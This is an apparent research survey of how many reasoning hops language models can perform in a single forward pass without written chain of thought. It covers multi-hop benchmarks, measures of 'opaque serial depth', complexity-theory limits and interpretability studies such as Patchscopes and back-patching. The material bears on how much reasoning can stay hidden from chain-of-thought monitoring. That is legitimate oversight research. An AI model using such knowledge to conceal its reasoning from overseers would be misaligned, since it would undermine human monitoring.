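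The filler was the same for every question, so its text can't contain intermediate results. It gives the model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. In a related test, Opus 4.5 had to recall two numbers and add them without seeing any worked examples. Repeating the question five times raised its accuracy from 65% to 85%.

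Every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score was a little under 0.6 times its two-hop score. The same proportional drop from three hops to four would have left it at about 19%, so it did worse on four hops than a constant failure rate per hop would predict. The longer questions used a different mix of templates, which could account for some of this.

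Recall seems to be harder for these models than chaining. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated both the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Models were better at adding N remembered numbers, which they can look up in parallel, than at following a chain of N facts.

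These results also help explain the 5% for year bridges in SOCRATES. Nearly all of Greenblatt's questions have a number as a bridge, and many use it to pick out a year. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on them, so numbers can serve as bridges. The low score for years therefore more likely reflects weaker models and less practice.

Google offers no way to switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted an answer as wrong whenever the model returned any reasoning. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the Gemini scores at a bit under 10%.

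### GPT-6 Astra

The most recent tests show a large jump in multi-hop reasoning with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any run. Subramani invented many of the questions for this test and left the answers out of the post so that later models would not train on them.

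Four of the prompts are versions of one question. The shortest starts from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The three longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it. The first describes it through the Danube, the second identifies the Danube through a city on the river, and the third identifies that city through a person born there. The hop counts below treat each look-up as one hop and counting the letters as another.

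| The question starts from | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani's rough estimate is that Astra can manage four or five hops, some of them involving fairly rare facts, and that Sol can manage two or three. The evidence is thin. Running one prompt 50 times gives a precise score for that prompt but little evidence about other questions of the same length, and the difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance. Surnames mostly have between four and nine letters, so only a few elements are plausible answers, and the 20% in the last row could come from guessing. The post also doesn't report whether each model knew the separate facts. Even so, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and often much better. Subramani suspects the reason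 is Astra's architecture, which passes information through the same layers more than once.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* supports the same conclusion, reporting that Astra scored 100% on 1,000 "n-hop lookup" problems with chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The post doesn't define the task, so the ten hops aren't comparable with Greenblatt's three or Subramani's five, which required the models to recall facts. Filler helped Astra on some tasks but not others. Adding 500 filler numbers raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points from 77%, while adding ten lowered its score on a set of numerical strategy problems by 14 points.

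### The route behind a right answer

An estimate of reasoning depth based on a model's answers depends on what counts as a hop. One of Greenblatt's three-hop questions asks for the flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. A model might go from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to the state, and from the state to the flower. But reference tables list the states in order along with their flowers, so a model could also have learned to go straight from 37 to the flower. It would then reach the same answer in two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes more generally that it is unclear whether a model breaks a chain into single hops or stores the combined relation as one.

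The experiment with Nadia and Scala shows that the model combined two facts it had learned separately, but even this experiment doesn't show when it combined them. Balesni and colleagues take the result as conclusive proof of latent two-hop reasoning. However, training the model to associate Nadia with Scala may also have led it to associate her with other things it connects with Scala, including Odersky. In that case, some of the combining happened during fine-tuning, and at test time the model could go from Nadia to Odersky without retrieving Scala first.

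Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, since a failure at either hop can produce one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of model internals that found failures at the second hop, where the model had the right bridge entity but its higher layers often didn't use it.

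## How many serial steps fit in one forward pass

A transformer's architecture limits how many serial steps it can perform in one forward pass on any question, whereas multi-hop tests only measure how many hops a model managed on the questions tested. The limit exists because a model can only build on a result from its last layer by writing a token and starting again from the first layer. The number of layers is a rough measure of this limit. In Google's Gemma 3 models, it ranges from 26 in the 1B version to 62 in the 27B version. But layers differ between architectures, and it is unclear whether a rescaling step, for example, should count as a separate layer.

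*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer unit, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that passes through no interpretable node. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable nodes are the input and output tokens, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass.

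To measure the path, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, or gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Each gate on the path counts as one step, and gates that run in parallel count together as one step. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, because pairs can be added at the same time, leaving four numbers, then two, then one. A sum of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

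The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit of limited size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a huge table listing every input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit.

### A toy network and Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces negative results with zero (1 step). That makes 2.
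2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and replaces negative results with zero (1). That makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2). That makes 3.

The total of 9 is only an upper bound on the depth, because a shallower circuit computes the same function. The network maps one number to another, and its graph consists of straight pieces. The definition allows any such function as a single gate, so the true depth is 1. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real language model is probably infeasible, so the figures for Gemma are upper bounds too.

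In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers let each position attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and the other four cover the whole input. A layer of the first kind has a depth of 169: 71 for attention, 28 for the MLP, 68 for four rescaling steps and 2 for adding the results to the residual stream. At the maximum input length of 32,768 tokens, a layer of the second kind has a depth of 181. Reading the input token and producing the final scores adds another 48:

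22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

These calculations take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that finds the longest path in a model's code in seconds. Its figures are about 28% higher because it follows the code exactly as written. For example, if the code computes a sum and then adds a constant, the program counts an extra step, although the constant could have been included in the sum.

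| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This model used about 11 billion parameters per token and had a depth of 4,096. Gemma 3 12B, which is dense (every token uses all of its parameters), had a depth of 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones. This is weak evidence, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. They also measured the mixture-of-experts model at a much shorter input length, but that matters little because, by their formula, the same change would lower the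 hand-calculated depth of Gemma 3 12B by only 128.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the same program on newer models and got the opposite order, with depths of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. They explain that the program counts a step that sorts tokens by expert. The sorting only makes the model run faster, and the model undoes it afterwards, so it adds nothing to the true depth.

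### NLS depth

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) defines a measure called natural-language-rooted node-separated (NLS) depth, which uses a more specific test for what counts as interpretable. A token interrupts the opaque path if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data.

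All of these conditions concern the architecture and the training recipe, so a developer can work out a model's NLS depth before training it. But the measure leaves out much of what training does. For example, if reinforcement learning makes a model's chain of thought unreadable, the model's NLS depth stays the same.

For a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of d numbers and an input of S tokens, the depth is roughly

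L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, with d = 1,152, this gives 26 × 76 = 1,976. A more careful calculation in the paper, which takes the 512-token windows into account, gives 1,954.

That is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model, although both measures count one forward pass. The main reason is that Sheffield and colleagues looked harder for shortcuts. Computing most of the rescaling factors alongside other operations accounts for more than half of the difference per layer. NLS depth also allows any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single gate, so a unit that multiplies two numbers by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero takes one step instead of three. Figures from the two measures are therefore not comparable.

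Among open-weight models, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, with a few exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's NLS depth is unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, adding 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in their definition that these steps count.

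Sheffield and colleagues estimate that NLS depth would double only every three to four years if developers kept scaling up standard transformers. Running the same layers in a loop can raise it much faster. Looping may be relevant to GPT-6 Astra, which had much higher multi-hop scores than its predecessor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's depth could still be two or three times that of the OpenAI models just before it.

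### One model, two depths

The depth calculated for DiffusionGemma depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. This text diffusion model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes. After each pass, the next pass receives the current tokens and a vector for every position. If these vectors are uninterpretable, the passes form one long opaque path, and the program gives a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model DiffusionGemma is based on. If they are interpretable, the path ends after each pass and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the figure for Gemma 4.

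Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry any information beyond a few candidate words. They rebuilt each vector using only the tokens the model gave a probability of at least 3%, and scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not fall. Most of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same or a nearby position. This is good evidence that the model doesn't usually need hidden information in the vectors, but average scores could hide particular problems where it does.

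NLS depth doesn't depend on such evidence. The vectors count as opaque under its rules because pretraining never tied them to human language, so DiffusionGemma has a high NLS depth.

### What an upper bound can show

If a computation needs a chain of more than 4,490 of Brown-Cohen's gates, Gemma 3 1B can't complete it in one forward pass, no matter how it was trained. It would have to write down intermediate results. Applying this limit to a particular task requires knowing the minimum depth of a circuit that can do the task, and nobody has that figure for questions like the one about Lennon.

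Most of the 4,490 steps in the bound are parts of sums, and a single hop may take hundreds of them, so the bound does not show that the model performs that many steps of reasoning. A model with a smaller bound than another does not necessarily have less depth, because one of the bounds may be looser, as with the sorting step.

Depth also leaves out work done in parallel. Doubling the input length adds only 8 to the depth of Gemma 3 1B, so depth would barely increase with aids such as the filler numbers that helped Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

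### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Complexity theory gives a different kind of limit, which applies as inputs grow without bound. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed depth and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. Most theorists believe that graph connectivity, deciding whether a path leads from one node to another, lies outside this class. If so, any such transformer must fail on some sufficiently large graphs unless it writes out intermediate steps.

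Graphs may have to be very large before a fixed number of layers is too few. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length n. Their construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 26 layers can handle inputs of length 16, and 62 layers can handle lengths of about 4 million. The theory therefore gives little reason to think a 62-layer model can't solve problems on graphs of ordinary size. But it only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

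In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, such as who instructs whom, and on questions that combine two, three or four of the facts. About 20,000 training questions were enough for the models to learn two-hop questions. Three-hop questions took 10 times as many and four-hop questions 100 times as many. With a smaller set of facts, they took 5 and 20 times as many as two-hop questions.

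Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. They have only three chain lengths to support that claim, but they also found a likely cause. With 20 relations to choose from at each hop, there are 400 possible two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop ones. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original number of examples. Teaching shorter chains first also reduced the multiple for four hops from 100 to 5.

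Linear probes could read all the intermediate people at the last position of the prompt. Patching showed that the model relied on the first one mainly in layer 1, on the second in layers 2 and 3, and on the later ones in higher layers. Yao and colleagues conclude that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of hops, and they prove a theorem to support this:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

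Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits per number, d the width of the residual stream and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof relies on the word order of the questions. In "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so anything the model works out about them before it reads the name has to reach the last few positions through the attention heads. The heads can carry only a limited number of bits per layer, and long chains of relations can combine in many ways.

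The theorem assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question, and it holds only for the least favourable sets of relations. It is also weak at realistic sizes. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million for the model in the experiments, so the theorem requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The evidence that extra hops take extra layers in practice comes from the patching, which shows only how this model solved the task. For a related k-hop task, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of k can be enough.

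### How much of the depth models use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for layer-by-layer reasoning in large pretrained models and didn't find it. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems and skipped one layer at a time for the first part of the text. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed how it processed the tokens that followed, but skipping one in the second half made almost no difference to that processing, apart from a few layers at the very top. The upper layers did affect the model's prediction of the next token, so Csordás and colleagues think these layers mostly refine the prediction.

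If each hop needed further layers, longer questions should depend more on the upper ones. To test this, they computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by the effect e(ℓ) of skipping each layer ℓ:

depth score = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

In a network of four layers with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. With effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it would be 3. The score did not rise with the number of hops on MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions, or with difficulty on competition mathematics.

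Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, replaced one token's vector at a time with an average vector to find the last layer at which the model still depended on it. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers for the later steps mattered up to about the same layer as those for the first step, roughly the middle of the network. If the model worked through the steps in order, it should depend on the later numbers into deeper layers.

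The depth score could miss some multi-hop reasoning because it counts only effects on later tokens. On the Lennon question, a model could look up Lennon's wife in the upper layers at "is" and output her name immediately, and the score would register little of this. The test questions were also a random sample, so the score may have stayed flat because the models failed at the longer questions.

The pattern does not seem to be inherent in transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, the later steps did use later layers. Fine-tuning Llama on such problems mostly failed to make later steps use later layers.

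The star-graph experiments in *The Depth Ceiling* also suggest that training often limits models before the number of layers does. In these puzzles, a model must trace a branch from its end back to its first node. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch, and it learned branches of three nodes but not four. Versions with 16 and 32 layers did no better. Yet in the earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead when their training included short problems as well as long ones.

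Large models showed the same gap between what they could learn and what they could do. Those fine-tuned on branches of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but some fine-tuned only on shorter branches did at those lengths. When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the steps, 20 training updates were enough for branches of 20 nodes. The researchers infer that the difficulty is discovering the whole procedure when training rewards only the final answer.

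More training data might raise the limit. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples for each type of graph, and the 32B Qwen models had 2,000. Xu and colleagues doubt that data alone would help, partly because the models fell from near-perfect scores to chance when the branches grew by a single node. But Yao and colleagues' models failed just as abruptly on four-hop questions when they had too little training data. They got 6% right with 50 times as much data as the two-hop training set, and everything right with 100 times as much.

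## Locating each hop of a two-hop question

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that longer questions use deeper layers, but they measured the effect of whole layers and did not look for intermediate results. Biran and colleagues looked for them by asking at which layer John Lennon becomes readable in the Lennon question, at which layer Yoko Ono does, and whether the timing differs when the model gets the answer wrong.

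They hypothesized that the model does the same kind of lookup twice, once for each hop. Lower layers would find Lennon at the "Imagine" token, attention would carry the result to the "is" token, and upper layers would find Ono there. Later papers call this the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis. Under it, each hop must finish before the next can start, and researchers can test for that order.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had already found partial support. They tested whether a prompt that described Stevie Wonder indirectly, as the singer of "Superstition", strengthened the model's internal recall of Wonder more than a prompt about someone else. They then tested whether stronger recall made the model draw more on what it knew about Wonder, such as who his mother was. On average, the evidence was substantial for the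 first hop but moderate for the second, and only the first-hop evidence grew with model size.

### Questions the model should be able to answer

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested four Llama and two Pythia models. Removing questions with likely shortcuts left 70,000 to 74,000 per model. They drew two samples per model from these. In the first, the model had answered both the full question and its first hop correctly (172 to 656 questions). In the second, it had answered each hop correctly on its own but failed on the full question (202 to 595 questions), so those failures must come from combining the facts.

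### Patchscopes

To find the entities, Biran and colleagues used a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Patchscopes*. The model describes one of its own vectors in words:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at one position and layer, for example at "Imagine" in layer 9.
2. Write a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever comes last. Biran's prompt has three examples, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with the placeholder "x".
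3. Run the second prompt, but replace the vector at "x" with the saved one at some chosen layer.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it describes John Lennon, the saved vector held enough information to lead it to him.

In symbols, the replacement is

h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where h(i, ℓ) is the saved vector from position i and layer ℓ, the starred symbols refer to the second run, and f is an optional conversion, needed for instance when the second run uses a different model. The logit lens is the special case in which f changes nothing and ℓ* is the last layer.

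Patchscopes can show how a model resolves a name over successive layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The vectors from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, the vector from layer 4 produced a description of a royal title, and the vector from layer 6 produced a description of Diana.

Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can add information. If a saved vector that encodes only the song title is inserted into the second run at an early layer, the remaining layers could then look up Lennon. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the second run can get the information from the vector, and that it has no access to the rest of the original question.

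Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared Patchscopes with a text-only baseline on tasks such as naming a country's currency. The baseline was the same model, given the original text and a question but no access to activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes averaged 38% and the baseline 64%. Success on such tasks is therefore poor evidence about what the first run had computed. For the Lennon question, a useful control would be to save the vector at "Imagine" from a prompt that doesn't ask about the performer. If Lennon appeared just as often, his name would not be evidence that the model had computed the first hop.

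### Where the two entities appear

For each layer of the original run, Biran and colleagues tried every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time. They counted the entity as present if any continuation named it. The table gives the share of questions where they found the entity and the average layer where it first appeared. The labels "Imagine" and "is" also stand for the corresponding positions in other questions.

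| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine", model right | Bridge at "Imagine", model wrong | Answer at "is", model right | Answer at "is", model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
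| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 65%, layer 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 52%, layer 17.2 |

In every model the bridge entity appears before the answer, as the hypothesis predicts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues also conclude that the bridge generally appears later when the model fails, and they suggest that the second hop then starts too late, in layers that no longer hold the necessary fact. The table supports this delay only weakly, since it is more than one layer in three of the six models, and in two others the bridge appears slightly earlier in the failures.

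The last column is harder to explain by a late first hop. In a third to two-thirds of the failures, Patchscopes decoded the right answer at "is", although the model gave a different one. The second run may have computed some of these answers itself. But the results suggest that the model sometimes computes the right answer and then outputs another.

Biran and colleagues also tested when information moves between the two positions. They stopped "is" from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. Combining this test with two kinds of reading, they detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases. In Llama 3 8B, they first detected it at layer 10.2 on average when the model was right and at layer 7.5 when it was wrong. The bridge appeared only at layer 11.9 in the wrong cases, so the information may have left "Imagine" before the model had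 identified Lennon. But for right answers, blocking attention had to make the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change in the text counted, and this looser criterion alone could explain the earlier detection.

### Back-patching

If the second hop fails because it starts too late, moving a vector from a later layer to an earlier one should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a vector from one layer, ran the same question again, inserted the vector at the same position in a lower layer, and let the run continue. For example, the vector at "is" from layer 20 could replace the one at layer 8, and layers 9 to 20 would then process it again.

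Biran and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted a failure as repaired if any pair produced the right answer. Back-patching at "Imagine" repaired between 32% of failures (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B), and back-patching at "is" repaired between 36% and 62%. In the Llama models it worked slightly better at "is", which they take as a hint that the later stages fail more often.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had reported a similar repair on 46 questions. They moved the vector for the first part of a question to the position where it is used to answer the second part. Accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers worked. Asking the model to think step by step gave 36%, but they allowed it only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning.

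### What a search over layers proves

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With so many attempts, some could give the right answer by chance. If each of the 496 pairs had a one in a thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others, 39% of failures would count as repaired. Real attempts are not independent, and nobody has measured the chance for a single meaningless patch. But the model knows both facts in these questions, so the right answer may already rank just below the model's top answer, where many kinds of disturbance could raise it to the top.

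The search proves that the model's weights can produce the answer if its activations take a different route, but not that a late first hop caused the failure. Biran's result that back-patching kept 100% of right answers right has the same problem, since an answer counts as kept if a single pair of layers leaves it right.

A convincing repair rate needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. The baseline could patch in vectors from unrelated questions or noise of the same size, or it could let the unmodified model sample as many answers as there are pairs. Biran and colleagues report neither. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), a study of written reasoning, uses similar controls. It repeats each patch with the same activations at a random, irrelevant position, and it separately patches in an entity from a different question. Another option is to choose the layers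 without knowing the answer, which removes the search altogether.

In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for ways of skipping and repeating layers that led a model to the right answer on mathematics problems. For Llama 3.2 3B, the search raised average accuracy over five levels of difficulty from 28% to 68%. They then trained a small network to choose the arrangement in advance. On test problems, its first choice scored 35.1%, against 32.8% for one ordinary sampled answer. With five attempts each, the scores were 51.2% and 43.8%. Rearranging layers therefore helps, but far less than the search results suggest.

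Their search also repaired failures by skipping layers without repeating any, which raised Qwen3-8B's average from 22% to 40%. A lack of layers can't explain those failures. Although these were not two-hop questions, the result shows that a successful rerouting doesn't by itself reveal why the model failed.

*Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) fixed the layers in advance, moving vectors from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. A classifier chose the positions, and in practice it chose nearly all of them. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model wrote out its steps. The net gain equals about 6% of the questions the model had failed, whereas Biran's search repaired 41–42% of failures in the same model. This gap overstates the effect of searching, because Jan and colleagues did not limit their questions to facts the model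 knew. Still, their result is better evidence that back-patching helps, because it doesn't depend on picking layers after seeing which ones worked.

### Stopping at the bridge

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, used Biran's data and reached a somewhat different explanation. They changed the word order to the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and examined 568 questions in which every entity was a person. Llama 2 7B preferred the right answer (here, Leopold) in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%, and the answer that skips the first relation (Mozart's own wife) in 5.3%.

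The word order helps to explain the errors. At "mother", the model hasn't yet processed the next relation, so the upper layers at that position prepare to output "Maria". Yu and colleagues found that the last position drew on this information more strongly in the failures. When the information arrived around layer 28, the few remaining layers made "Leopold" more likely, but they made "Maria" more likely still. Yu and colleagues say this partly agrees with hopping too late. The second hop comes late, but it also competes with a strong signal for the bridge. This fits the cases in which Biran and colleagues could read the right answer but the model still gave a wrong one.

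Yu and colleagues then added a trained connection that lets layer 6 attend to the vectors of higher layers from a first run. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%. In one example they inspected, the connection carried vectors from layers 27–30 at "mother" back to layer 6 at the last position, much as back-patching would. But the comparison model was not fine-tuned, so some of the gain may come from training on this type of question.

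### When the answer appears first

*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the hop-aligned hypothesis itself. It applies Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, whose questions have up to four hops, and keeps only those for which a model got the full question and every single fact right. If the hops happen in order, the first bridge entity should appear at the subject (the entity named in the question) before the final answer appears at the last token. These are the average layers at which each first appeared:

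| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the averages follow the expected order in both models, which agrees with Biran's results. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appears before the first bridge, which the paper calls layer-order inversion. By this measure, GPT-J shows no inversion at any length, though its four-hop sample has only 42 questions.

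Among the Llama 3 questions on which Patchscopes found both entities, the final answer came strictly first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. Inversion therefore occurs on some two-hop questions, but not often enough to reverse the average order.

The paper's explanation, which it calls recall-and-extract, is that early layers recall many associated facts at once, at several positions, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the ones relevant to the answer. Different routes can then contribute to the same answer:

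P(answer) ≈ P(hop route) × P(bridge) × P(answer given bridge) + P(direct route) × P(answer by direct route) + other routes

Suppose a model takes the hop route with probability 0.7 and the direct route otherwise. On the hop route it gets each of the two steps right with probability 0.8, and the direct route gives Ono half the time. The model then answers Ono with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.448 + 0.15, or about 0.6. In this account, the hop-aligned circuit is only the most likely route, and a shortcut is a case where the direct route determines the answer.

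Recall-and-extract also predicts that back-patching will help, because the late vector would make up for weak recall in the early layers. The success of back-patching therefore doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

### How far to trust the early readings

Most of the layers in the table are very early, and Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy. Random continuations often mention countries and cities, which may happen to match an entity in the question. The measure also records the first success among many attempts, so one accidental match can make an entity seem to appear early. If the final answers of longer questions were more often well-known places, chance alone could produce inversions that become more common as questions get longer.

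*Layer-Order Inversion* tries to reduce the noise by keeping only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when the filter applies to the whole dataset, and to 0.8 when it applies to each question separately. But similarity to the question doesn't measure chance matches. A more direct check would measure how early the same outputs name the answer to a different question of the same type.

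Even a reliable early reading might reflect a guess that the model never uses, so the paper also intervenes on the activations. It adds noise to the subject's starting vector, saves the damaged activations, and puts them into a normal run, one position and layer at a time, to measure how much the probability of the right answer falls. In GPT-J, damage to the early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than damage at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, damage at the last tokens had a much smaller effect than damage at the subject.

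The causal evidence is thus weakest in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, where the early answer seems to have little effect on the output. GPT-J's output depends on early activity at the last tokens, but the model shows the expected order on average. Its result still counts against a strict sequence of hops, because something useful reaches the end of the question early. Adding noise can't show whether this early signal is the final answer. A sharper test would replace it with the signal for a different answer and check whether the output changes to match.

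The hop-aligned route remains a reasonable account of what these models usually do on two-hop questions, but the evidence that they follow any fixed order on longer questions is much weaker.

### Facts in the wrong layers

A model can find the bridge early enough for the second hop and still fail at that hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines this failure in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on almost the same kind of invented facts as Wang and colleagues used. Both studies held 5% of the single facts out of all two-hop training questions.

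After long training, the model could use these held-out facts as a first hop with over 80% accuracy, but almost never as a second hop. Wang and colleagues had traced such failures to facts missing from the upper layers. The new study explains why ordinary training doesn't store them there.

The logit lens located the bridge entity at layer 5, at the token for the first relation. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced the vector there with one for the same entity from a different fact. In the Lennon example, the replacement could come from a question about "Jealous Guy" instead of "Imagine". They also replaced the vector for the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that no copy of the original answer could remain there.

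Early in training, such swaps usually made the model answer wrongly. Later, as the model improved on new questions, it answered correctly after most swaps. Replacing the bridge vector with noise, however, did make it answer wrongly. The trained model therefore needs the bridge entity at this point in the computation, but can use it regardless of which fact produced it.

The second hop fails because of how the model learns single facts. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", Lennon's name is in the input, so the lower layers can look up Ono and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. In the two-hop question, Lennon becomes available only after layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the look-up. Training never required them to learn this for a fact that it presented only on its own. The paper describes this as a mismatch between the layers.

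Two experiments support this account. A linear formula predicted the final vector almost perfectly from the layer 5 vector for single facts, but fitted much less well for two-hop questions. Blocking attention between the relevant tokens in layers 6 to 8 made little difference to accuracy on single facts but reduced it to nearly zero on two-hop questions.

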